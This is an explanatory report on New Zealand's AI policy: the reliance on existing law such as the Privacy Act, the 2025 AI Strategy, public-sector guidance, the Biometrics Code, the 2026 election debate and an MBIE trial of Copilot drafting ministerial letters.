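# New Zealand's AI policy in 2025: the national strategy, the public-sector framework and the biometrics code

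## The laws, institutions and principles in place before 2025

In 2025 New Zealand published a framework for the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in government agencies, its first national AI strategy, voluntary guidance for businesses, and a privacy code for biometrics, the technology that recognises or analyses people by their faces, voices and other traits. Only the code has legal force, because the Privacy Commissioner issued it under the Privacy Act 2020. Ministers and officials issued the other three as policy and advice.

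- 26 June 2024: A Cabinet committee considers a proposal to rely on existing law instead of a standalone AI law, meaning a single statute written specifically to regulate AI. Cabinet agrees in July.
- January 2025: The Government Chief Digital Officer (GCDO) launches the Public Service AI Framework.
- 8 July 2025: The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) publishes the AI Strategy and, with it, the guidance for businesses.
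- 21 July 2025: The Privacy Commissioner issues the Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025 (the Biometrics Code).
- 3 November 2025: The Biometrics Code comes into force. Organisations already running biometric systems get until 3 August 2026 to comply, as Rijo notes in *Explaining New Zealand Privacy Act 2020* (2026).

### The Privacy Act 2020

The decision against a standalone AI law rested on the view that New Zealand already had laws that apply to AI. Judith Collins, the minister who took the question to Cabinet, gave privacy, consumer protection and human rights law as examples in MBIE's *Approach to work on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). These laws are largely technology neutral, meaning they set duties without naming particular technologies. A few months later, the law firm Simpson Grierson gave much the same description and found no New Zealand law specific to AI.

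The most detailed official guidance on AI concerns the Privacy Act. The Act covers businesses, government agencies and community groups of any size, as well as individuals, except for most domestic uses. It also covers overseas companies that carry on business in New Zealand, even if they have no office there. Personal information means information about an identifiable person, whether or not it is true, so it includes deepfakes and false chatbot output about a named individual.

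The Act is built on a set of information privacy principles, of which there were 13 until 2026. An organisation may collect personal information only if it needs it for a lawful purpose (principle 1), and must generally get it from the person concerned (2), openly (3) and by fair means (4). It must keep the information secure (5), let people see and correct it (6 and 7), take care that it is accurate (8) and not hold it for too long (9). Principles 10 and 11 limit use and disclosure to the purpose for which the information was obtained, subject to exceptions. Principle 12 covers sending information abroad, and principle 13 covers unique identifiers. European data protection law requires an organisation to have one of a fixed list of legal grounds, such as consent, before it handles personal data. The New Zealand Act has no such list and relies on the principles instead.

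Some of these principles are hard to reconcile with the way developers build AI. *Artificial intelligence and the Information Privacy Principles*, guidance from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner in September 2023, begins with training data. Developers of popular text and image generators gather data from all over the internet, so a business that adopts such a tool can seldom tell whether the personal information in the training data was collected fairly. The Act has an exception for publicly available information, but the Office advises caution in relying on it, since scraped data may include social media profiles that only logged-in users can see. The Office also warns that a company may breach principle 10 if it trains a model on customer records it collected for another purpose. The principles apply to output too, since someone who asks a chatbot about a named person and gets an answer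 has collected personal information about that person.

The Office gives the example of a landlord who uses an online text generator to write letters to tenants. The Act applies to the landlord as it does to a bank. The Office advises the landlord to keep tenants' details out of the prompts, to check whether the provider stores the text or trains on it, and to ask whether the tenant is comfortable with the arrangement. It also expects any organisation to assess the privacy impact before adopting an AI tool, and to have a person review the output before acting on it, though it adds that people who oversee computers often fail to notice mistakes. These expectations are advice on how to comply with the principles, which are the law.

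Enforcement of the Privacy Act is mild. The Privacy Commissioner can investigate with or without a complaint, as Digital.govt.nz's *Domestic legislation* explains, and can issue a compliance notice ordering an organisation to put things right. Ignoring a notice, or failing to report a serious privacy breach without a reasonable excuse, is an offence with a maximum fine of NZ$10,000. If the parties to a complaint cannot settle it, the case can go to the Human Rights Review Tribunal, which can award damages. In November 2026 the Commissioner, Michael Webster, said in *When it comes to privacy, New Zealand needs to lift its game* that compliance remained too low, and he called for a stronger Act. In his office's survey that year, 73% of New Zealanders supported large court-ordered fines for serious breaches. Parliament has so far left the fines unchanged but has added principle 3A, which since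 1 May 2026 has required an organisation that obtains someone's information from a third party to take reasonable steps to tell that person, unless an exception applies.

The Act also lets the Commissioner issue codes of practice, the power used to make the Biometrics Code. A code changes how the principles apply to one industry, activity or kind of information, and becomes part of the law. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Codes of practice* lists seven, including older ones for health information, credit reporting and telecommunications. Under the text of the Act in the Cyber Policy Portal, a code may not reduce people's rights to see and correct their own information. Parliament can also cancel a code, because codes are "disallowable instruments", according to *Privacy and dealing with information about people*, a guide for officials who design legislation. People enforce a code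 in the same way as the principles, by complaining to the Commissioner and, if necessary, going on to the Tribunal. The Commissioner could therefore write binding rules for one use of AI that involved personal information without waiting for a new statute.

### Four other statutes

The Human Rights Act 1993 bars discrimination on 13 grounds, including sex, race, disability and age, in areas such as employment, housing and the supply of goods and services. It also covers indirect discrimination, where a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage without good reason. For example, an employer might screen job applications with software that was trained on past hires and marks down people with gaps in their work history. Women who had taken time out to raise children could complain without proving that anyone meant to exclude them. The Human Rights Commission would first offer mediation,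 and the Tribunal that hears privacy cases could then decide the case. But applicants who never learn that software screened them have little reason to complain.

The Fair Trading Act 1986 forbids businesses to mislead people in trade, even by accident. If a shop's chatbot tells a customer that faulty goods carry no right to a refund, the shop is as liable as if a staff member had said it. The customer can bring a claim, and the Commerce Commission, which enforces the Act, can take the shop to court.

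The New Zealand Bill of Rights Act 1990 applies to the state and to private bodies that perform public functions. If the police ran live facial recognition on a crowd of protesters, people in the crowd could argue that this was an unreasonable search or an unjustified limit on their freedom of assembly. A supermarket that scanned its customers would normally fall outside this Act, so the customers would have to rely on the Privacy Act. New Zealand courts cannot strike down a statute for breaching the Bill of Rights. If Parliament expressly authorised this police use of facial recognition, a court could declare the law inconsistent with protected rights, but the law would remain in force.

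The Official Information Act 1982 lets people ask ministers and government agencies for information they hold, and agencies normally have 20 working days to decide on a request. The Act also entitles people to written reasons for decisions that affect them. Someone whose benefit was stopped after a computer model flagged their claim could therefore ask the agency why. Saying only that the model flagged the claim would be a poor answer, but the agency may struggle to give a better one if it bought the model from a supplier that keeps the workings secret. Agencies can withhold trade secrets unless the public interest in release outweighs the harm, and the Ombudsman can review a refusal.

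### The Treaty of Waitangi and Māori data sovereignty

Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840, and New Zealanders regard it as a founding document of the state. In the English text the chiefs ceded sovereignty, while in the Māori text they gave the Crown a right to govern and kept full authority over their lands and their taonga, or treasures. Courts generally enforce the Treaty only where a statute refers to it, but governments accept that it places duties on the Crown. Collins told Cabinet in 2024 that developing and using AI might create such duties.

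Māori data sovereignty is the claim that Māori should govern data about or from Māori people, language and culture. Its supporters regard such data as taonga, a word the Office of the Privacy Commissioner also uses for Māori information in its AI guidance. The Office had heard three complaints in particular: systems built overseas work less accurately for Māori, developers collect Māori information without first building trust, and Māori have no part in decisions to build or adopt tools that affect them. After meeting the Data Iwi Leaders' Group, which speaks for tribes (iwi) on data, Collins reported a shared view that the danger for Māori was missing out on better services. A tribe could hold both views, but only the complaints to the Office concern who controls the data.

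In July 2026 the Privacy Commissioner again urged that privacy protection go together with recognition of Māori perspectives on data, according to *Privacy Commissioner Urges Māori Voice in the Future of Data* (Tukaki, 2026). MBIE staff raised Māori data sovereignty when the ministry consulted them on an internal AI policy. The ministry dropped the policy in March 2026 without telling them, according to *MBIE abandons AI policy in same month AI expansion recommended* (Pennington, 2026).

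### Who does what

MBIE handles AI policy for the wider economy. In 2025 it reported to Shane Reti on AI, after he replaced Collins as Minister of Science, Innovation and Technology in a January reshuffle (AgScience, *Shane Reti loses his Health job but succeeds Judith Collins*). Collins remained Minister for Digitising Government, so she was still responsible for the GCDO, the official who leads AI adoption across government agencies. The GCDO writes guidance, helps agencies run trials and negotiates terms with suppliers, but each agency makes its own decisions about AI.

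Both ministers have since resigned, effective 7 April 2026, according to the New Zealand Gazette's *Resignation of Ministers* (2026). Under a second Gazette notice, Paul Goldsmith took over the digitising portfolio, now combined with the public service portfolio, and Penny Simmonds became science minister. Both still held those posts in August, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Ministerial List* (2026). An election followed on 7 November, and the parties were still negotiating over a new government in early December. Goldsmith leaves office on 8 December, according to 1News' *Luxon steps in as acting finance minister as five ministers depart* (2026); Simmonds is not among the five departing ministers. Erica Stanford is to take over Goldsmith's digitising role as acting minister, according to News Wire's *Luxon becomes acting Finance Minister as five ministers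 leave* (2026), an article written by AI.

On 1 April 2026 the GCDO's functions also moved, from the Department of Internal Affairs to a new Government Digital Delivery Agency inside the Public Service Commission, the body that oversees the public service, as dns.govt.nz's *Government Digital Delivery Agency established* records. The government mainly wanted to cut costs, and hoped central buying would save up to 30 percent of a projected NZ$13 billion in technology spending over five years, according to Scoop's *Public Service Digital Transformation Accelerates*. Under the same announcement, the new agency's chief executive was given the GCDO role, and dns.govt.nz's *Government Digital Delivery Agency* names Sir Brian Roche, the Public Service Commissioner, in that job. The agency's stated aims include better use of AI, and it has a group for Māori digital matters, according to the Public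 Service Commission's *Government Digital Delivery Agency*.

The Privacy Commissioner is an independent regulator and does not take direction from these ministers. Webster held the post throughout 2025 and was still in it in late November 2026. When Collins consulted him in 2024, he agreed that New Zealand did not yet need a law specific to AI. He also thought the government's programme would take too long. Organisations were already making decisions about AI without clear guidance. He wanted officials to settle how existing law applied, partly to find out whether it needed strengthening.

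### The OECD AI Principles

For general direction, Cabinet turned to the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Cooperation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies. The OECD adopted them in 2019 as the first agreement between governments on AI, and revised them in May 2024. They have two halves. The first consists of five values for everyone who builds or uses AI:

- well-being, and growth that is sustainable and shared widely
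- human rights, democracy and the rule of law, with fairness and privacy among the rights to be respected
- transparency, and systems whose results people can explain
- systems that are safe, secure and robust
- accountability

The second half is addressed to governments and recommends that they:

- invest in AI research and development
- foster an inclusive ecosystem that enables AI
- shape a policy environment that supports AI and works across borders
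- build people's skills and prepare for changes in the labour market
- cooperate internationally on trustworthy AI

Endorsing the principles is a political commitment. The 2024 Cabinet paper describes them as "soft law". No one enforces them, but adherents are strongly expected to put them into practice, and the OECD periodically reviews their progress. New Zealand had endorsed the principles before 2024, and MBIE lists a fresh endorsement among that year's Cabinet decisions. Endorsement gives individuals no new rights. Someone refused a loan by an opaque system, for example, cannot sue over the transparency value and would have to use the Privacy Act or one of the other statutes.

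### The Algorithm Charter and the position in late 2024

In July 2020 the government's statistics agency, Stats NZ, launched the voluntary Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand. More than 20 government agencies signed it, including the Ministry of Social Development, Inland Revenue and the Department of Corrections. They promised to explain in plain English how algorithms inform their decisions, to build in a Māori perspective consistent with the Treaty, and to consult the people affected. They also promised to check their data for bias, to have their algorithms reviewed for unintended effects on privacy and human rights, to keep humans in charge, and to give people a way to challenge decisions.

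The charter covers simple scoring formulas as well as AI, and an agency's duties increase with the risk. Each agency rates how likely its own algorithms are to cause harm and how many people that harm would affect, and it must apply the commitments where it rates the risk as high. No regulator checks these ratings, and the charter sets no penalty for agencies that break their commitments.

Beyond this, New Zealand had little AI policy and no national AI strategy at the end of 2024. MBIE's *Additional Item* (2023) shows that an earlier Cabinet asked officials in July 2023 to develop a programme of AI work across government. Collins's paper a year later asked for much the same, by September 2024. Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making*, a law firm's guide last reviewed in December 2024, lists only non-binding guidance or principles on AI outside privacy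 and data security law.

In late 2023, the GCDO surveyed more than 50 government agencies and found that most were at an early stage of using AI, wanted help with privacy, security and bias, and lacked people with AI skills. The state accident insurer, ACC, had tried generative AI for back-office work, and health agencies were exploring its use in care.

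## The national AI Strategy and the decision against a separate AI law

### The Cabinet decisions of 2024 and 2025

The government describes its AI policy as a light-touch approach. In a June 2024 Cabinet paper that MBIE later released, Collins explained that this meant ministers should consider new regulation only to unlock innovation or address acute risks. If they do regulate, they should avoid a standalone AI law and adapt existing mechanisms, preferring ones they can change quickly, such as voluntary guidance, industry codes, technical standards and audit requirements.

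The paper does not define an acute risk, so ministers have to judge when a harm is serious enough to count. Collins's formal recommendation was also looser than her argument. She asked the committee to agree to a "proportionate and risk-based approach" and to prefer existing mechanisms, but not to adopt the acute-risk test.

Cabinet confirmed the policy on 30 June 2025. In the paper for that meeting, MBIE's *Going for Growth* (2025), Reti argued that businesses are best placed to decide how to use AI. The minute, which MBIE released with the paper, records that Cabinet agreed to signal a "light touch, principles-based approach" through the AI Strategy. Cabinet also agreed that the Strategy would commit the government to rules "no more restrictive" than those of comparator countries in the OECD.

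That commitment limits how strict regulation can be but sets no minimum. The limit depends on which countries New Zealand is compared with, and neither document names them. Many OECD members are bound by the EU's AI Act, so a government that chose Denmark or Ireland as its comparator could pass fairly strict rules and still keep the promise. Australia had no standalone AI law in 2025, so a comparison with it would leave much less room for regulation. The commitment's wording does not appear in the Strategy that MBIE published eight days later.

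### What the AI Strategy contains

MBIE's *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is mainly about getting businesses to use AI. MBIE argues that New Zealand should not try to build foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that other AI products run on. Developing one often costs hundreds of millions of dollars and needs enormous datasets, most of which large technology companies control. MBIE would prefer New Zealand firms to adapt other people's models to local problems and build specialised products where they have an advantage. Its examples include Halter, a company worth US$1 billion that combines AI with wearable devices for cattle, and Te Hiku Media, a Māori media organisation whose speech recognition model transcribes the Māori language with 92% accuracy.

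MBIE names four barriers to wider use and pairs each with a government action.

| Barrier | Matching action | New in July 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses are unsure how existing law applies to AI and what rules may come | A promise of stable, enabling policy based on existing law and the OECD AI Principles | No, it restates the 2024 decision |
| AI seems complex and raises worries about privacy, security and ethics | The business guidance | Yes, though Collins had already asked for it by June 2024 |
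| Businesses do not understand AI or see its value to them | Publication of the Strategy itself | Yes |
| Too few people have AI skills | University courses, education funding, company training and help for business mentors | Mostly existing or separately funded |

The skills action comes with funding from the 2025 Budget, including NZ$213 million for tuition and training subsidies, but MBIE does not say that any of it is reserved for AI. Much of the rest of the Strategy also describes earlier decisions. The tax credit for research and development dates from 2019, and changes to the investor visa took effect in April 2025. A NZ$71 million research platform, which MBIE presents as a first step towards an advanced technology institute, is for work on superconductors, cryogenics, magnets and processed materials.

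Reti told Cabinet that publishing the Strategy had no immediate financial implications. Agencies would pay for related work from their existing budgets or from money approved separately. He called the Strategy "symbolically important" and expected the business guidance to matter just as much in practice. The Strategy was partly meant to improve New Zealand's reputation with investors. The country ranked 40th of 188 in an index of government readiness for AI and 35th of 36 in an index of AI activity, and Reti noted that many such indices include whether a country has a strategy. Publishing one could therefore raise New Zealand's score even if businesses changed nothing.

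### What it leaves out

The Strategy has no numerical targets for uptake, skills or investment. A June 2025 draft under the same main title, *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), listed four measures of success: AI spending under the research tax credit, business use of AI in an official survey, enrolments in relevant degrees, and the country's place in the readiness index. It gave the direction in which each should move, but no figures. Before publication, MBIE dropped the list, a plan to refresh the actions in 2026 and a possible review of copyright policy from 2027. Without targets or measures of success, it is hard to tell whether the Strategy is working.

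The Strategy does not mention the Treaty of Waitangi by name. Collins had told Cabinet in 2024 that AI might create Treaty obligations, but Reti's 2025 paper has no section on the Treaty. MBIE does cover Māori data in a case study. It acknowledges that developers may train models on cultural knowledge without consent, and reports that Te Puni Kōkiri, the Ministry of Māori Development, is "exploring ways" to prevent commercial misappropriation. Officials had written in the draft that the ministry was developing policy, with work due by 2026.

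The Strategy also omits severe risks from advanced AI. The draft's national security passage warned that hostile states, criminals and terrorists could exploit AI, and described how the intelligence agencies would watch for such threats. The published version refers only in general terms to managing risks and protecting people from harmful or negligent use. It discusses neither AI-assisted attacks nor systems that people can no longer control. Its closest reference is a complaint that media coverage of "dystopian scenarios" and misuse makes businesses less sure of AI's value. Security officials had a separate programme on sensitive technologies, so some people in government may have been working on these risks, but businesses and the public could not learn about that work from the Strategy.

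### The argument against a standalone AI law

The government's case, spread over the two Cabinet papers and the Strategy, has four premises:

1. Existing law is technology neutral, and Parliament can amend it where it falls short.
2. AI has so many uses that rules based on predicted ones would be too broad.
3. Uncertainty about the law holds businesses back from using AI.
4. Wider use of AI will bring large economic gains.

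If all four are true, a standalone AI law would add cost and delay for little extra protection.

### Whether existing law is enough

Existing law already covers much of the harm from AI, such as that caused by misleading chatbots and discriminatory hiring software. The law can also change without a standalone AI law, as it did when Parliament added principle 3A to the Privacy Act and the Privacy Commissioner issued the Biometrics Code.

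In a comment he asked Reti to include in the 2025 paper, the Privacy Commissioner agreed that New Zealand did not need specific AI regulation "at this stage". But he wrote that known gaps in regulation put the country behind its peers, and that he had yet to see any analysis of where existing rules worked and where they failed. He proposed updating the Privacy Act as an achievable first step. Cabinet reaffirmed its reliance on existing law a year after he first asked officials to clarify where it fell short, and before they had shown him. Reti promised changes "based on evidence", but his paper did not propose a review to collect that evidence.

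Laura McClure, an MP for the governing ACT party, tried to fill one gap with a bill on harmful deepfakes, which she introduced as an individual member and not as part of the government's programme. The bill passed its first reading in May 2026 and was still before a select committee in October, according to NEWS WIRE's *AI policy in New Zealand's 2026 election, party by party* (2026), published by a site that labels itself AI-powered.

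Most of the existing statutes depend on complaints, and people cannot complain about AI systems they never learn of. This is a stronger argument for a standalone law than the existence of gaps, and amending each statute separately would not easily fix the problem. A single law could require organisations to disclose their use of AI and test risky systems before using them, and could make one regulator responsible for checking compliance. An amendment to the Privacy Act could achieve some of this, but only where personal information was involved.

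Māori data experts can point to a gap in technology-neutral law. The Privacy Act protects identifiable individuals, but a tribe's traditional stories or place names may not identify any living person. Copyright generally belongs to a known author or that author's employer and eventually expires, so it is poorly suited to knowledge that a community has passed down over centuries. If a company trains a model on such material, the tribe may have no right to enforce. Parliament would have to create one, either in a standalone AI law or in a separate law on cultural knowledge. The gap is therefore a stronger reason to create new rights than to pass a standalone AI law.

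### Whether AI is too general to regulate

In 2024 Collins warned that regulation based on "predicted uses" or "speculated harms" might be too broad in many contexts and hurt productivity. The European Union's experience gives her warning some support. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models before adopting it in 2024. A small country that copied an early draft would have had to rewrite its law as well.

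But the warning about regulating a general-purpose technology applies most strongly to a law that puts the same duties on every AI system. The EU's Act bans a few uses, puts heavy duties on others, such as software that screens job applicants, and leaves most software almost untouched. New Zealand could regulate in the same way, or pass a short law covering only uses that have already caused harm. The Biometrics Code is similarly narrow, covering only one kind of AI use. The warning therefore supports narrow rules, which a standalone law can contain.

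Business groups could make a better argument based on New Zealand's size. Most of its firms buy AI from overseas, and a foreign supplier may not be willing to meet special requirements for a market of about five million people. Local firms would then lose access to some products or have to prove compliance for systems they did not build and cannot inspect. A plumbing company probably could not afford the lawyers that a large bank could. A law that accepted overseas safety assessments and exempted low-risk uses would avoid many of these problems, although someone would still have to decide which uses were low-risk.

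In April 2025, MBIE consulted selected universities, research institutes and industry bodies on a draft strategy. They broadly agreed that New Zealand needed one. Many also wanted the government to intervene more directly, by developing policy more intensively and investing in national capability and infrastructure, though this did not necessarily mean they wanted more regulation. The AI Forum, the main industry body, was positive on balance, but its members' views varied.

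### What holds businesses and the public back

The survey evidence on legal uncertainty is thin. Collins cited a 2021 survey by the data company Qrious, in which only 28% of businesses said they understood the legal and ethical implications of AI well. The survey predates ChatGPT, and a business can be unsure of the law and still use AI. She also cited a survey by the accounting software company Xero, in which 78% of New Zealand respondents worried that AI was moving faster than regulation. Small businesses with that worry may want more rules, but the government promises few.

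There is better evidence for a shortage of skills. In 2023 the technology company Datacom surveyed senior leaders at 200 larger firms and found that 48% used some form of AI. The share rose to 67% in 2024, before the government published the Strategy or the business guidance, so uncertainty had not stopped larger firms from adopting AI quickly. Among the remaining third, a small group, 43% gave lack of expertise as their main reason for not using it.

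Smaller firms were much further behind. The telecommunications company Spark and the New Zealand Institute of Economic Research (NZIER) found in 2024 that 68% of small and medium businesses had no plans to evaluate or invest in AI. MBIE contrasts this with Australia, where 38% of such firms did not plan to adopt AI. The two surveys used different wording, so the gap between the countries may be smaller or larger than 30 points. MBIE suggests that many owners do not see how AI would help them. In a survey of workers by the research company Verian, 97% had heard of AI but only 34% could explain clearly what it was. Guidance and training could help with this whether or not Parliament regulates AI.

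Public mistrust is harder to reconcile with the government's argument. Ipsos found in 2024 that New Zealand had the second-highest concern about AI products and services among 32 countries. The Privacy Commissioner told Cabinet about a 47-country study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, in which New Zealanders were the least likely to show high acceptance of AI and four in five did not think current regulation was adequate. He argued that low trust and poor business readiness both reflected uncertainty about risks and legal requirements, and that stronger safeguards would increase the use of AI.

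He may be right, but these polls measure attitudes, and people often use technology they say they distrust. None of the figures the government cites shows whether businesses or customers would use more or less AI under a standalone law. They do suggest that promising light regulation addresses only a small part of what keeps people away from AI, and may add to the public's worries.

### The NZ$76 billion estimate

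In his foreword to the Strategy, Reti puts the potential gain from generative AI at NZ$76 billion by 2038, or more than 15% of GDP, a figure from a 2024 report by Microsoft and the consulting firm Accenture. He told Cabinet the gain was "up to" NZ$75 billion and explained that the 15% was growth above a baseline forecast. The NZ$76 billion is consistent with 15% if it is the extra output in the single year 2038, in an economy that would otherwise produce about NZ$500 billion. It is an estimate of what widespread adoption could add, and Reti's "up to" makes it a best case. Microsoft sells generative AI and Accenture advises companies on using it, so both benefit when businesses believe the estimate.

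In the draft, officials had included this estimate alongside others that Reti left out of his foreword. One of those, from NZIER and Spark, was that a 20% increase in the use of advanced digital technologies could raise GDP by between 1.15% and 2.08% a year. It concerns a smaller change and a wider range of technology, so it neither confirms nor refutes the larger number. AI has also become far more capable since 2024, and the true gain could be higher than either estimate.

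Microsoft and Accenture estimated the value of using AI but did not compare legal systems, so even a very large gain would not settle the question of a standalone law. MBIE claims that countries with clear strategies and supportive policies consistently outperform those with fragmented or restrictive ones. It cites a 2023 Brookings Institution article by Denford, Dawson and Desouza, *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies*. Cluster analysis groups similar cases. It cannot show by itself that a strategy caused a country to do better, because rich countries with strong technology industries may be both more successful with AI and more likely to write good strategies. MBIE would need to compare similar countries before and after they adopted different policies, and it offers no such comparison.

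### The 2026 election

The dispute moved into party politics in September 2026, when Labour, the largest opposition party, released *Making AI work for NZ* (2026). Labour promised an Office of AI to coordinate work across government under a senior minister, clear standards to keep people accountable for decisions that affect others' lives, and payment for creators whose work AI companies use. It criticised the light-touch approach for leaving too many decisions to large technology companies, but the release did not promise a standalone AI law. NEWS WIRE reported that the plan also included an online safety regulator and a ban on non-consensual deepfake pornography. Labour's technology spokesperson, Reuben Davidson, said the plan would replace the Strategy, but could not say what it would cost.

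The Greens went further in October. Their plan would ban fully automated decisions in public services that could substantively affect someone's life. People could challenge or opt out of AI-assisted decisions, and government agencies would have to list their AI systems in public registers. An AI office would grow into an independent AI Commission, and auditors would examine high-risk algorithms. The Greens also wanted research into New Zealand language models to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. This departs from the Strategy's focus on adoption.

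National, which led the government, defended the Strategy. Simmonds called it proportionate to the risks, warned against regulating "hypothetical scenarios" and did not want a separate AI office. National's coalition partner ACT also saw little need for Labour's online safety regulator, though ACT's leader, David Seymour, wanted someone in government to monitor developments overseas. All the parties with a published AI policy agreed that new data centres should supply their own power.

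The election on 7 November left the choice between these positions open. National, ACT and New Zealand First won 65 of the 130 seats, one short of a majority, according to NEWS WIRE's *Winston Peters stays silent as coalition talks with Opportunity begin* (2026). The opposition had no majority either. The three parties needed the Opportunity Party's support, and Prime Minister Christopher Luxon opened formal talks with it after ruling them out during the campaign, as Xinhua's *New Zealand PM says coalition negotiations could take time after election deadlock* (2026) reports. In *Kingmaker or spoiler?*, Oliver (2026) thought a government was unlikely to form before the new year.

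Talks were still continuing when 1News published *Seymour says Luxon played caretaker reshuffle 'with a really straight bat'* (2026) on 7 December. With no new government, there was no new AI policy, and the 2025 Strategy remained in place under caretaker ministers. The five demands that the Opportunity Party calls non-negotiable cover prices, political reform, health, oceans and climate, but not AI. A deal on those terms would let National keep its light-touch approach, unless Opportunity asked for changes to it in a wider agreement.

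## Voluntary guidance for government agencies and businesses

New Zealand has no standalone AI law, so ministers and officials mostly rely on guidance to influence how agencies and businesses use AI. Officials advise organisations to take steps such as assessing a tool's risks before buying it. No regulator checks whether organisations follow this advice, and they face no penalty for ignoring it.

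The guidance is voluntary, but agencies and businesses must still obey existing laws. A ministry can legally skip a recommended privacy assessment, but if its new AI tool then exposes people's medical details, it may have breached the Privacy Act. Following every recommendation would not make the ministry immune from liability, though a record of careful checks could help it show that its safeguards were reasonable.

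### The Public Service AI Framework

Paul James, then the GCDO, launched the Public Service AI Framework on 30 January 2025. It covers all forms of AI in public services, according to the Department of Internal Affairs' *Public Service AI Framework* (2025). Its vision is for agencies to adopt AI responsibly, so that they modernise services and get better results for New Zealanders. The Government Chief Digital Officer's *Public Service AI Framework* lists five principles, which adapt the OECD AI Principles:

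- inclusive, sustainable development
- human-centred values
- transparency and explainability
- safety and security
- accountability

It also has six "pillars". These describe the GCDO's own programme of work and put no duties on other agencies:

- governance, to support transparency and human accountability
- guardrails for safe and responsible use
- capability, meaning knowledge and skills
- innovation, including safe ways to test AI
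- social licence, meaning the trust of the public and of public servants
- global voice, meaning New Zealand's reputation abroad as an AI partner

The GCDO encourages agencies to follow the Framework but states that it is "not binding". Unlike the Algorithm Charter, it has no signatories. The GCDO lists obligations that agencies must still meet when they use AI. Besides the Treaty and the statutes on privacy, human rights and official information, the list includes the Copyright Act, the Public Service Act and the Public Records Act, which requires agencies to keep proper records of their work.

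### What the generative AI guidance adds

An agency could not use the Framework alone to decide whether to approve a particular tool. In February 2025, the GCDO gave more practical advice on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. This advice, the New Zealand Government's *Responsible AI Guidance for the Public Service* (2025), expanded on interim advice from 2023.

Under the guidance, each agency should put a senior official, such as its chief digital officer or chief risk officer, in charge of generative AI. That person sets the agency's rules and manages the risks. Agencies should also publish their policies, assess the risk of each use and oversee the riskier ones more closely. In one worked scenario, the official sees that a proposed system is likely to cause a serious privacy breach and lets the project go ahead only after the staff behind it provide a privacy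 impact assessment, find ways to reduce the risk and test the system internally.

The GCDO recommends a privacy impact assessment for any test or use of generative AI. Staff should enter government information into a public chatbot only if the information is already public or the agency would be willing to publish it. Agencies should certify and accredit every system before staff use it, and block unapproved tools. Their contracts should require suppliers to notify them of significant changes, because software companies often add AI features to programs agencies already use.

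People remain responsible for what an AI system produces, so staff should check its output against trusted sources. The GCDO "strongly" recommends a public register of each agency's AI uses, with exceptions such as classified work. Agencies should also explain how the public can challenge a result that AI helped produce. For projects with Māori data, the GCDO suggests involving tribes and finding out whether the supplier shares the data with anyone else.

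### The advisory panel and the work programme

The Government Chief Digital Officer (GCDO) set up an expert advisory panel in June 2025, according to the Policy Hub's *Artificial Intelligence*. The Policy Hub, a group at Victoria University of Wellington, is the panel's secretariat. Michael Witbrock, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, chairs the panel. Its five other members include the privacy consultant Frith Tweedie and Te Taka Keegan of the University of Waikato's AI institute. The GCDO sets the panel's direction and can ask it to review an agency's AI work. Under the terms in the GCDO's *GCDO appoints AI panel to guide responsible AI use in public service*, members serve for up to two years and only give advice, so they cannot stop a project they think is unsafe.

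The *Public Service AI Work Programme*, from the Government Chief Digital Officer (GCDO), is a two-year plan to speed up the use of AI. Of its 15 initiatives, four provide shared tools and data, five concern customers and partnerships, and four build staff skills. Only two come under safe and responsible AI: an assurance model, which would give agencies a standard way to check that their AI systems work as they should, and safety and security certification. Without an assurance regime, agencies largely assess themselves, so these initiatives could supply some of the checking that the guidance lacks. But the GCDO was already developing such a regime in February 2025, and the Policy Hub was still helping with it around early 2026.

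### How much AI agencies use

In 2024, 37 of the 50 agencies surveyed reported at least one use of AI, according to the Government Chief Digital Officer's *Full results*. The later figures come from the Department of Internal Affairs' *AI in the public sector* (2025) and the Government Digital Delivery Agency's *cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)*.

| Year | Organisations reporting | Uses of AI | Uses in operation |
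|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 37 | 108 | 15 |
| 2025 | 70 | 272 | 55 |
| 2026 | 59 | 545 | 167 |

Part of the rise in 2025 came from surveying more organisations. In 2026, fewer organisations took part but they reported twice as many uses, about nine each, so AI was spreading within agencies. The survey counts a tool that summarises meetings the same as a system that helps decide who gets support. The published 2026 results do not include how many agencies have a responsible official or a public register, so they cannot show how many follow the guidance.

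The GCDO recommends training. In a 2025 survey by the Public Service Association (PSA), a union for public servants, only 12% said they had received training in using AI at work, the NZ Herald reported.

### AI drafts of ministers' letters

Suppose a ministry wants AI to draft its minister's replies to letters from the public. One letter, from a woman whose visa is delayed, mentions her pregnancy and names her employer. Under the GCDO's guidance, the responsible official would check the ministry's policy and rate the risk. Staff would assess the effect on privacy, and the security team would accredit the software. The ministry would train its staff and choose a system it controlled rather than a public chatbot. Someone who knew immigration policy would check each draft for invented facts. The ministry would record this use of AI in its public register and tell people that AI had helped to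 write the reply.

The GCDO could not punish the ministry for ignoring this guidance. But if the ministry acted on false details the AI had invented about the woman, it might breach the Privacy Act's accuracy principle. She could use the Act to ask what information the ministry held about her.

*Assessing the use of CoPilot to enhance Ministerial processes*, by Templer and Jackson, describes MBIE's March 2026 trial of drafting with Microsoft's Copilot. Neither author is a complete outsider, since Templer works for MBIE and Jackson, of the Policy Hub, is an observer on the GCDO's panel. Of the seven users, four had supporting material, such as earlier letters and policy documents, and three did not. Experts and managers marked the drafts out of 30 for accuracy, tone and four other qualities. On simple letters, the drafts averaged 28 with the material and 18 without it. On difficult letters,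 they averaged 24 with it and 23 without, and users had to give Copilot more direction. Anecdotally, drafting was four to ten times faster. Seven users are too few for precise comparisons.

According to the assessment report that Pennington obtained, some drafts contained invented content, while others strayed outside the minister's portfolio, struck the wrong tone or left blanks unfilled. Most staff accepted the first draft or made only minor edits, which the assessors said increased the risk of errors, though they thought MBIE's existing review process kept that risk low. Three of the drafts got full marks, and accepting a good first draft is reasonable, but reviewers have less reason to check every sentence when most of what they read is correct. The guidance depends on human review more than on any other safeguard, and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner had warned in 2023 that people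 who oversee computers often miss mistakes.

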